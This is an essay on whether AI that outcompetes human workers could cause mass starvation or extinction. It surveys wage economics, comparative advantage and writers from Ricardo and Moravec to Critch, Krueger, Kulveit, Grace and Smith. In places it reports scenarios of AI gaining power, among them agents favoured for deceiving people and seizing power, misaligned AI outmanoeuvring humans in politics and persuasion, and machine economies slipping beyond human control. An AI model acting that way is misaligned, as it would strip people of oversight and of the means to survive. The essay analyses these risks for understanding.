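# Could AI that outcompetes human workers cause mass starvation or human extinction?

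## The claim and the economics needed to judge it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if machines can do all human work more cheaply than people can, people could lose their wages, then their food, and eventually go extinct. On this view, the harm comes through ordinary trade, as employers hire the cheaper worker and landowners sell to the higher bidder, and no machine needs to attack anyone. Since the early nineteenth century, economists have debated a milder claim, that machines can leave part of the workforce without work, and most came to reject it. The debate has reopened because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task a human worker can, including physical tasks when it is combined with robots.

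The argument forms a chain of five links:

1. AI comes to match human ability at all work.
2. Employers replace people with it.
3. Wages fall below subsistence, so that a day's pay no longer buys what a worker needs to stay alive.
4. People have no other way to get food.
5. The deaths go on until nobody is left.

Each link can fail even if the ones before it hold. Even if AI matched people at everything, patients might still want a human nurse, or legislators might reserve some jobs for people. Employers might replace millions of workers who then find other work at decent pay. Wages might collapse while people live on savings. A famine might kill most of the poor but spare everyone who owns a farm or a share in the machines.

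A collapse of wages requires only the first three links in the chain, mass starvation also requires the fourth, and extinction requires all of them. Wages are only one way to get food. The economist Amartya Sen used the word "entitlement" for the food a person can get by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as a gift. People would starve en masse only if all of these sources failed, including transfers, which are income received without working or selling anything, such as pensions, benefits and charity.

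Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, guessed at a one-in-three chance that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He added that he was not predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare and charity. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that the process could end in extinction, but she concedes that losing jobs alone would "probably not herald extinction". Her case depends on people also losing their investments and political influence. One of her readers objected that even if a single person owned every AI and abolished every transfer, that person's family would still eat. Another answered that this assumes the owner stays in control of the machines. Losing control of AI is a real worry, but unemployment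 by itself does not cause it.

### How a market sets wages

In a competitive market, the wage follows the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Suppose a bicycle repair shop has two work stands and charges $30 a repair. One mechanic working alone repairs eight bicycles a day. A second adds six repairs, and a third adds four because he often has to wait for a stand. Ignoring the cost of parts, the third mechanic brings in $120 a day, so the owner will pay him up to that amount. If she offers much less, a rival shop in the same position will outbid her. The other two mechanics also earn $120 a day, since they are no better at the job than he is. If one of them held out for $200, the owner could let that mechanic go and lose only four repairs a day.

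If the shop hires a fourth mechanic without adding a stand, he may add one repair a day, and the wage has to fall to $30 for the shop to keep all four. Robots that repair bicycles as well as a person have the same effect as hiring more mechanics, possibly a hundred of them. More stands would raise the wage again, because each mechanic would have more to work with. In formal models of wages after AGI, the outcome depends largely on whether the number of workers, including robots, grows faster than the equipment they use. Robots also limit pay directly, because once a robot does the same repairs for $20 a day, no owner will pay a person more than $20 for them. Full automation means this has happened throughout the economy, so that machines can produce everything people consume without human labour, at lower cost than with it.

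Survival, however, depends on how much food a wage buys, not on its dollar amount. If bread costs $4 a loaf, the mechanic on $120 earns 30 loaves a day. Suppose automation halves his pay to $60, but automated farms and bakeries cut the price of a loaf to $1. He now earns 60 loaves and eats better on half the money. Suppose instead that his pay doubles to $240, but the owners of data centres bid for the wheat fields and the price of a loaf rises to $120, so he earns only two loaves. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can buy enough food and other necessities to stay alive, so it is a quantity of goods. We therefore can't tell from a forecast of lower wages whether workers could survive unless we also know what AI will do to the price of food. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers do far better if AI is much better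 than people at the jobs it takes, partly because of its effect on prices, though the argument does not assume that AI will soon replace all human labour.

### Advantage, inputs and shares

A worker or machine has an absolute advantage at a task if it does the task better than others. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time or resource. Someone has a comparative advantage at a task if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than others can, even if they do it worse. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith borrows a textbook example that goes back to Paul Samuelson. A venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend closing deals. Everyone has a comparative advantage at something, even a person who is worse than everyone else at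 everything. But Barnett points out that this can be true even if the person's wage is too low to buy enough calories.

Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more productive. The repair stand is a complement to the mechanic, and the robot is a substitute for him. This relation can change, as it did in chess. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) describes a 2005 online tournament in which teams of people and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. In 2017 the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing, and after that a human partner could no longer improve the computer's play.

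Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs being counted grow in the same proportion. If doubling the inputs doubles output, returns are constant. They are decreasing if output less than doubles and increasing if it more than doubles. Barnett explains constant returns by imagining an exact copy of the Earth, including every worker, tool and field, which would produce as much as the original. In practice, land is a fixed input, meaning that production needs it but investment cannot increase it. If technology stays the same, doubling only the workers and machines will therefore less than double output.

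The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages. It can fall while wages rise. If a country's income goes from 100 to 300 and its total wages from 60 to 90, with the same number of workers and the same prices, the labour share falls from 60% to 30% even though the average wage rises by 50%.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists usually respond to fears of automation with an objection more than a century old, that they rest on the lump of labour fallacy. This is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so any work a machine takes over is lost to people. Scott Wolla, in the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), traces the fear back to 1589, when Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine to protect the knitters. His main example is American farming, which employed 41% of the workforce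 in 1900 and only 2% in 2000. Total employment did not fall, because factories and then other industries hired the people who left farming.

ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that when a machine makes something more cheaply, the saving goes into higher wages, profits or lower prices. Whoever receives the saving spends it, which creates demand for other goods and for people to make them. Since human wants have no obvious limit, there is no obvious limit to the work either. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the answer, calls the present alarm the old fallacy "with updated branding". The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz also argues that AI has been advancing since at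 least 2012 without destroying jobs on a large scale, Fortune (2026) reports.

The charge is right against anyone who argues that because AI has taken a million jobs, a million people will never work again. But it does not settle the case of AGI, for two reasons.

One objection to the standard reply is that machines could do the new work. Susskind calls the reply the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". He agrees that technology increases the amount of work, but says the reply forgets that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor", as HRM Online quotes him. Satellite navigation helps taxi drivers only while people are the best choice to drive taxis; after that, it helps driverless cars. Susskind notes that British farms produce about five times what they did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. Those who left found other work because there were jobs that no machine could do. AGI, by definition,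 could do those jobs and any that nobody has thought of yet. People who raise the fallacy often switch at this point, without saying so, to the premise that AI won't be able to do every job people can. ITIF, for instance, also argues that AI shows no sign of being able to do the work of plumbers, police officers or flight attendants. That may be so, but it needs its own evidence.

The other reason is that an economy can have a job for everyone at a wage too low to feed any of them. Wolla writes in an essay for the St. Louis Fed that if wages are too high for employers to hire everyone who wants a job, either technology raises productivity or wages fall until employers do want to hire them. Nothing in the second case stops wages from falling below what workers need to live on. Barnett remarks that one can always "create" a job for somebody willing to work for next to nothing. The lump of labour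 debate has mostly been about the number of jobs, which doesn't show whether workers can afford food.

### Ricardo's machine and Leontief's horses

The idea that machines might leave people unneeded dates back to David Ricardo, an English economist who helped found the discipline with *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo was at first optimistic about machinery. If stocking-makers lost their jobs to a machine, he thought, the capital that had employed them would still exist and its owner would put it to work on something else. He retracted this view in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the book's third edition. The encyclopedia entry *The Machinery Question* describes the chapter as a recantation that began a debate still going on.

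Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays each year's wages. His workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to live on. One year he has half of them build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and food and necessities worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, which is £7,500 less than before. As long as the machine keeps up his profit, he has lost nothing and has no reason to care, but the workers whom the missing £7,500 would have fed have lost their living. Ricardo concluded that the same cause that raises a country's net income, the part that goes to owners, may "render the population redundant". He then gave a starker case, in which a farmer with a hundred men finds that he would get a larger return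 by feeding fifty men's food to horses, and replaces those men with horses.

Ricardo did not want to stop machinery. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention for the sake of clarity, and that real ones come gradually. He argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and in time hire again, and that a country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad. Part of this reassurance rests on his assumption that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which would no longer hold under full automation.

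Ricardo had described animals replacing workers, and Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, several times compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief noted that when a steady harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses, the "productivity" of the horse rises every year until the last one is gone. Output per worker is an average, so it can rise while the marginal product, and with it the wage, falls. In 1983, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he added that a farmer could not have kept his horses and put off buying a tractor by feeding them fewer oats. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, and they mostly disappeared.

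Yet Leontief did not expect people to meet the same end. In the 1979 article he wrote that "human beings are not horses"; they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. His best-known line on the subject, from 1982, is that until governments found new ways to distribute income, "everyone would starve in Paradise" if machines suddenly provided everything without work. He pointed to the prosperous Iowa farm, where a family worked far fewer hours than 50 years before and lived far better, because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that about nine in ten of that family's neighbours had meanwhile left farming, and that the steadily rising unemployment Leontief forecast never came, though wider inequality did.

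Writers today hold three views. Grace thinks people who can no longer compete for wages will also lose their property and political power to more capable AI, and eventually their lives. Smith argues it is possible, and perhaps likely, that comparative advantage and a much richer economy would keep people in well-paid work even if AI did every task better. Barnett thinks wages may well collapse, but people could still live comfortably on income from other sources.

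## The case that economic displacement could end in extinction

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described in his book *Robot* (1998) how ordinary market competition could wipe people out. He compared it to what happened to South America's marsupials. Ten million years ago, he wrote, the sea separated South America from North America, and marsupials filled the roles of rats, deer and tigers in the south. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals arrived from North America with slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought that in a "completely free marketplace" superior robots would do the same to people. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage at length in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

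In Moravec's account, robot-run industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who can't afford what they need to live die out. Suppose two automated manufacturers want the same river valley, one for a factory and the other for solar panels. Each can bid up to what the valley would earn it. The farmer who rents the valley grows wheat for customers who have lost their wages, so she can't match either bid, and when her lease ends, wheat is no longer grown there. In this passage, Moravec doesn't calculate whether land and energy are scarce enough for this to happen everywhere.

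He immediately qualified the forecast, writing that no real market is completely free because governments make people and companies do things the market would not, above all by collecting taxes. If governments used that power well, he wrote, people could live "in high style on the fruits of robot labor, perhaps for a long while".

Moravec had described how this might happen five years earlier, in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In his scenario, food gets cheaper but people lose the income to buy it. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people make a living by serving and amusing each other. But robots don't buy haircuts or concert tickets, so the money people spend on food goes to the robot industries and never comes back. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy. Moravec called this extreme ridiculous. The industries' owners would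 still collect dividends and spend them, and a majority with no dividends would vote to change the system. He proposed taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, while gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

All of this depends on people staying in charge. Moravec expected the vote to be one of the few advantages they kept, and thought their main job would be to make sure the robot industries kept supporting them. He wanted laws written into the companies' software, including clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one. But he thought communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, and that voters would have no control over machines that had left for space. There, an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten" for its materials and energy. Moravec thought this might be the usual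 fate of people who waited too long on Earth before turning themselves into machines and joining the rest.

Joy concluded that, on Moravec's view, humans "clearly face extinction". Moravec had already rejected that word in a 1995 interview with Wired, which Elon University has reproduced. He said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. The two men disagree partly about whether machine descendants count as us. Moravec was fairly optimistic that flesh-and-blood people would survive in the medium term. The Futurist reported in 1999 that he expected humanity to have a long, idyllic retirement, beginning perhaps as early as 2050, though people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

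### A machine economy that needs no people

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), describes another way displacement could lead to extinction. One of the several kinds of risk it lists is the "economic displacement of humans", in which most people have no power to bid for the survival of their own species.

In this scenario, AI gradually replaces workers until most trade and consumption takes place between nonhuman entities. Critch and Krueger write that many would find this future bleak, but that it is "not yet a global threat to human survival". The threat grows if autonomous corporations (companies that run without people) outcompete and replace human institutions. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Idealists might set up the first of these companies to make finance or supply chains more transparent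 and efficient. Later ones might move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the others.

At some point these companies might form a closed loop. An automated mine sells ore to an automated smelter, the smelter sells metal to a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. If enough industries link up this way, they form a machine economy that can sustain and expand itself without human workers or customers. People would then lose what Critch and Krueger call their trade leverage. Today, a mining company that poisons the local river risks a strike by its workers and a boycott by its customers. A company whose workers and customers are all machines faces neither risk.

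Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if it changes the Earth on a global scale and people can't stop or reverse what it does. A machine economy could be prepotent as a whole even if no single company in it was especially powerful. Its growth would then be dangerous because people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, low radiation, and a narrow range of temperature and air pressure, while machines can already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so an economy that kept transforming the planet without regard for people would be likely to breach one of these limits eventually, by using up resources or giving off waste. Critch and Krueger say that any one way of making the Earth unlivable is improbable, but that there are many ways it could happen.

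Hunger is only one way people could die in this account. Even people with enough food and money would suffocate if the machine economy made the air unbreathable. Protecting them would therefore require enforceable limits on what the machines did to the environment, as well as money.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "unstoppable" to "deadly". Critch and Krueger compare a prepotent technology chosen at random to a planet chosen at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But a machine economy that grew out of the present one would not be random, because it would start on a habitable Earth, with pollution laws in force and human owners who need breathable air. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the first changes might not be fatal, and say the danger comes from changes compounding over time. They also say the leading corporations might coordinate to give people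 something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. They worry that nobody would have decided to build the machine economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

They don't estimate how hard it would be to make it safe. They cite sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, and also cite research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without an incident.

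Critch and Krueger's first tier of risks is the deployment of AI that people cannot survive. They put displacement in a second tier, "hazardous social conditions" that make a first-tier event more likely, along with reckless races between AI developers and the weakening of people's minds and bodies as machines do everything for them. They also say that they aren't trying to show that extinction from AI is likely. They mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that a species could die out even though it had the means to save itself at every point along the way. That possibility deserves more attention here because it describes a world in which voters could have taxed and regulated the machine economy but never did.

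### How people might lose the means to respond

Moravec was counting on governments to step in, and Critch and Krueger don't explain in any detail why they would fail to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, tries to explain this. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human labour and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Kulveit and colleagues think that once AI removes it, voting and buying will lose much of their force as well.

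What people buy with their wages determines what companies produce. As income shifts to automated companies, production shifts towards what those companies buy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer even as their share of the economy and their say over it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the prices of land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. This is the same mechanism that Moravec described.

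Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given citizens bargaining power. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and keeps order with machines has much less reason to listen to them. How real governments treat people they don't need is an empirical question. People have also shaped culture so far by writing books, teaching children and deciding which ideas to pass on. AI could come to produce most of what people read and watch, and some of that content could exploit their weaknesses.

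The three losses make each other worse because each blocks the obvious remedy for the others. Suppose people see their incomes falling and want parliament to tax AI companies. The companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax. Voters get their news and advice from systems that the same companies run. The government depends on those companies for most of its revenue and is afraid of driving them abroad. Kulveit and colleagues say that people might eventually not control enough resources to keep themselves alive.

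This could happen even if AI never disobeys anyone. An obedient AI would pursue its company's interests, and a company that gives up profit to protect people may lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues that competition among corporations and armed forces acts as a form of natural selection, favouring AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He concludes that humanity could lose control of its future, which is a broader claim than that people would starve.

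The idea of a gradual slide is older than either paper. Joy's essay also quotes a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which says people might accept more and more machine decisions because they turned out better, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without people ever handing power to machines or machines seizing it. Joy learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to answer the argument.

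Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues restated their case in *Position* (2025), written for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Other research has begun to look for small-scale versions of the problem among people who use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies cases in which relying on an AI assistant may leave someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. It notes that deferring to an assistant isn't harmful in itself, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe something more permanent and more deeply built into society. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. Studies like this can tell us about the early stages of the process, but not whether it would end in extinction.

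### Would people let it happen?

A serious criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that almost nobody in it fights back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, observes that every feedback loop in the paper makes things worse. He thinks this is sociologically and historically implausible, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks people's expectations of advanced AI, as well as the technology itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

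Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that things will end well. He says only that events could branch, reverse or jump. The objection is strong if people organise early, because a general strike is a serious threat only while power stations and ports need people to run them. If people wait until they have lost their jobs, they will have lost much of their bargaining power too.

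*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful about timing. It argues that a coup, whether by AI or by people using AI, might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it, while a slow loss of influence would be easier to study as it unfolded. People could also use powerful AI to help them respond, provided its goals were not badly at odds with theirs. The post adds that human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, so handing some decisions to well-behaved AI could give people more real control over their future. To answer this, Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that a gradual loss of influence also destroys people's ability to notice it and act. Their account of culture and politics is meant to do this, but it describes a possible mechanism that nobody has yet observed in full.

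A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong raised another objection. The reader agreed that these trends could concentrate power dangerously, but expected a few people, or plainly misaligned AI, to gain it, not for everyone to lose it. Kaczynski's passage described a small elite that still controlled the machines and no longer needed anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed and harmless, like domestic animals. Even extermination, which would be about as terrible as anything people could do, would leave the elite alive, so humanity would not be extinct.

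People could also lose power without dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an outcome in its own right, in which people might stay numerous and prosperous but have no real influence over where civilisation goes. To meet its test, people must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on machines is not enough, since people delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the rules. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path on which AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford basic survival needs. Yet the final consequence it lists is that humans lose autonomy, and it doesn't list extinction. It also argues that much of the protection would have to come after the jobs had gone, by making sure that people's needs were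 met.

### Does unemployment lead to extinction, or only come with it?

Grace's essay, *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, begins by reducing the standard argument that AI could cause extinction to three premises: people will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into agents that act in the world on their own, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Grace calls the most commonly discussed scenario, in which one extremely capable AI decides to kill everybody, a wild corner case, because capable agents usually get their way by more ordinary means.

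People use their abilities to earn salaries, invest, make alliances, persuade others and win political fights. An AI agent with its own goals could beat them at all of these. Grace argues that it would be odd if people were so outclassed that nobody would hire them but could still compete as political strategists and persuaders. Unemployment is only the most visible part of a general loss of power. She concedes that losing jobs alone probably wouldn't end in extinction. She also allows that people could all be unemployed and safe, if the AI cared about them in the right way, or could be killed while still in work.

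The argument is convincing about AI's abilities but too quick to infer power from ability. A bad investor can earn roughly what the market earns by buying a fund that holds shares in every large company, and a frail billionaire doesn't lose her house to stronger neighbours. The law protects both the investor and the billionaire. Grace could answer that laws depend on politics, another contest on her list that she expects people to lose. But that answer works only if AI agents take part in politics for their own ends. If AI beat every human lawyer and investor while working for human clients, it would move money and influence between people, perhaps a great deal of both, without taking either away from people as a whole.

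Grace's premises show that unemployment and extinction could both result from AI that is more capable than people and has different goals, not that unemployment causes extinction. If she is right, keeping people in work by law would not remove the danger, because the same AI could still outmanoeuvre them everywhere else. And if AI stayed under human control, the loss of every job would not by itself lead to extinction in the way she describes.

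### Starvation through prices, or the loss of all power

These writers make two different arguments that are easy to confuse. In the first, the institutions around the market don't have to change. Courts still enforce contracts and machines still obey their owners, but people without wages can't afford food and land at the new prices, so they starve. Moravec's passage about the free marketplace is the purest example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the same process up to the point where people can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues include high prices as one part of a larger argument.

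None of them claims that prices alone would kill everyone if the government still looked after its citizens. Moravec thought taxes could prevent it, perhaps for a long time. High prices are also less likely to cause extinction than mass starvation, because someone who owns a farm can eat what she grows, whatever an automated company offers for the land. She would starve only if she sold the farm and ran through the money, or lost the farm, for example to a property tax that rose with the land's market value. Rising prices could kill enormous numbers of people who own nothing while making the remaining landowners very rich.

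In the second argument, people lose their wages and everything else they could have used to protect themselves. Grace, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues all hold versions of this view. Grace's version depends on AI agents with goals of their own, while Kulveit and colleagues think obedient AI could be enough if it serves companies and states that no longer need people. Critch and Krueger mostly belong in this group too. In their scenario, people first become unable to bid for what they need, but they die because nobody can stop the machine economy.

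The argument from prices would fail if food stayed cheap or if governments paid everyone a decent income. The argument from lost power would still stand, because people without power could not make anyone keep paying them. But it is much harder to prove. Voters, officials and owners would all have to lose control for good, and whatever replaced them would have to let people die even though keeping them alive might cost very little.

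## The case that markets would keep people employed and fed

The argument from prices starts with people losing their wages. Noah Smith doubts that most people would lose them, even if AI became better than they are at every task. In a 2024 post on Noahpinion, which he reposted with clarifications in 2026, he bases this view on the fact that AI needs computing power, or compute, and people don't.

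However fast companies build data centres, compute is limited at any moment, and its owners will rent it to whoever pays most. AI is therefore used where it is most valuable, and people do the other work. Employers would hire people who are slower than AI because AI is limited, just as the venture capitalist hires a slower typist because his own hours are limited.

Smith gives an example in which a human doctor keeps her job even though an AI is five times better at it. One unit of compute can run an AI doctor for an hour's appointment, which is worth $1,000, while an hour with the human doctor is worth $200. But the same unit of compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine gives up $1,000. The human doctor has nothing nearly so valuable to do with her hour. Smith doesn't give a figure for her engineering, but if it were worth $20, she and the AI would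 produce $2,200 between them with the AI doing the engineering and her seeing the patient, compared with $1,020 if they swapped.

Smith thinks the job could also pay well. If AI made the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, average income might eventually reach $10 million, and people that rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He doesn't claim any of this is guaranteed.

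### Why a job might not pay enough to live on

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't determine what the job pays. The writer Charles Dillon, who shares Barnett's objection, notes that around a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though each of them has a comparative advantage at something.

Changing one number in the doctor example shows the problem, though this extension is not Smith's. While compute costs $2,000 a unit, no patient will rent it for an appointment worth $1,000, so the human doctor can charge up to the $200 her hour is worth. Now suppose so many data centres open that the price falls to $50. An hour with the AI doctor then costs $50, and the human does a fifth as much doctoring in an hour, so she can charge at most $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and the economy still produces more if she works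 than if she stays at home. But she earns at most $100 in a ten-hour day, which isn't enough if her food and rent cost $200 a day.

She might not earn even the $10. If an AI clinic would pay $30 an hour for her consulting room, the room is worth more than her work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, by the blogger Steve Newman (2024), argues that most jobs use valuable inputs, and that AI may get better results from them. Few people would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate, or put a human driver in a delivery van if AI drove more safely. Hiring a person also takes effort, and an AI might finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to somebody. One of Newman's readers replied that AI would be too expensive for such jobs, because it would be busy with things like fusion research. This is the same as Smith's argument, which works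 only while compute stays expensive.

In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the related problem that future production lines might be designed for AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Economists call production "O-ring" when one faulty part ruins the whole product, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. At present this protects jobs, because an AI's occasional mistakes can ruin the work around it. Trammell pointed out that it could instead exclude people once AI becomes more reliable than they are. A company might then refuse to let a person do even a tenth of the job, at any wage.

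Smith argues that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant compute became, though technologists often tell him that he underestimates how cheap it will get. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and that demand raises the value of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of using AI as a doctor would therefore keep rising, no matter how many chips there were.

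This is a prediction about demand, and it could be wrong. The price of renting one more unit of compute limits the doctor's pay. If the supply of compute grows faster than the demand for it, that price falls, and her pay falls with it. Patel and his guests discuss evidence on both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell describes Moore's law, the steady cheapening of computation, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because we run out of uses for it. But an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more compute and better chips. Patel thinks this is because smarter AI models make each hour of compute worth more. If that continues, Smith could be right about wages, but three years is a short record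 compared with decades of falling prices.

### Limiting the supply of AI

In the 2026 repost, Smith stresses that his optimism depends on something that limits AI but doesn't limit people. This could be compute or legal restrictions on how much land and energy data centres may use. A limited energy supply alone isn't enough, because people need energy too. If companies could turn any amount of energy into compute, they might outbid people for energy. Smith thinks this is unlikely soon because making chips is difficult and expensive. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

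In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Newman asked why that would stop anyone. Newman argued that if each new AI pays for itself quickly, someone who cared only about growth would put everything, including the farmland and electricity that keep people alive, into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. If the newest kind of factory became too expensive, companies could build more of the previous kind. Smith agreed with the point about older factories. He said that whether the long-run limit holds depends on technology, and that he didn't know the answer.

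Smith and Newman eventually agreed on most points. People would have plenty of work if nature or law limited the supply of AI, and they wouldn't need work if governments shared out the wealth. If neither happened, a potentially large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace every human skill. Newman expected no serious natural limit. Smith preferred to restrict electricity to data centres, which he called the "one simple super-regulation" that would stop AI from crowding people out. In 2026 he still wanted laws of this kind, though perhaps not the hard cap that the US senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

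A cap on data centres' electricity use would do more to protect people's energy supply than to protect their wages. Chips and software keep improving, so each year data centres could provide more medical appointments with the same electricity. The price of an hour with an AI doctor could fall to $50 even under a strict cap, unless demand for AI's other work grew as fast as efficiency.

### Is AI a worker or a tool?

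Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, reached a hopeful conclusion with a different argument. He agrees with Barnett that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages, but objects to Barnett treating AGI as a huge addition to the number of workers, which lowers wages unless equipment or technology keeps up. Crawford asks why we shouldn't treat AGI as capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that people work with. Companies invest in chips and AI models much as they once invested in looms, and more capital per worker has usually raised wages.

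But a machine's effect on wages depends on what it does, not on how a company's accountants classify it. The robots in the bicycle shop were equipment too, yet they lowered the mechanics' pay. Crawford replies that earlier machines also replaced people. Power looms replaced weavers, and shipping containers replaced dock workers. Wages rose anyway, because most machines still needed people to run them and because growing sales and new industries created other jobs. Susskind's objection to this is that people got those jobs only because machines couldn't do them.

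Crawford doesn't expect to reach that point suddenly. He thinks AI will soon replace most call-centre workers, but that doctors will last much longer because their mistakes can do serious harm, the law requires a licence and patients like dealing with a person. Some of the lost work could turn into shorter weeks and earlier retirement instead of unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Pascual Restrepo thinks the pace of change depends on what is holding automation back. If it is a shortage of computing hardware, wages change gradually and workers have time to find other jobs. But if automation is waiting for better algorithms, it comes in sudden leaps, and workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large temporary premiums while others' pay collapses.

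In the meantime, Crawford expects people to move into management. A software engineer would lead a team of AI programmers, and a writer would edit the work of AI journalists. Many more people could start companies, since they would need little money and no skill at motivating staff. When AI became good enough to run the companies too, people would act as the board of directors, setting goals and checking the results. People would work only if they enjoyed it.

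By this stage, people in Crawford's scenario live on what they own, or on some other source of income that he admits he can't foresee, rather than on wages. Barnett thinks this is possible too, so they disagree less about the outcome than Crawford's criticism suggests. Crawford's board of directors also leaves out anyone who owns nothing, and a driver who loses his job to a robotaxi doesn't get shares in the robotaxi company.

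### Who would buy the output?

Crawford's second objection, which many people find more intuitive, is that if AI does all the work and nobody earns a wage, nobody can buy what the AI makes. A bakery can replace its bakers with machines, but it still has to sell the bread. If every company replaces its workers, they all lose their customers. Crawford thinks the economy would settle into some balance before that happened, and finds it absurd that the most advanced technology in history could leave all of humanity starving.

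This argument overlooks other customers. As Moravec pointed out, the owners would still have money to spend. They could buy yachts or invest in more machines. Governments could buy hospitals or weapons, and companies could buy from one another, as they do in Critch and Krueger's machine economy. The economist Anton Korinek argues in his talk *The economics of transformative AI* that the economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

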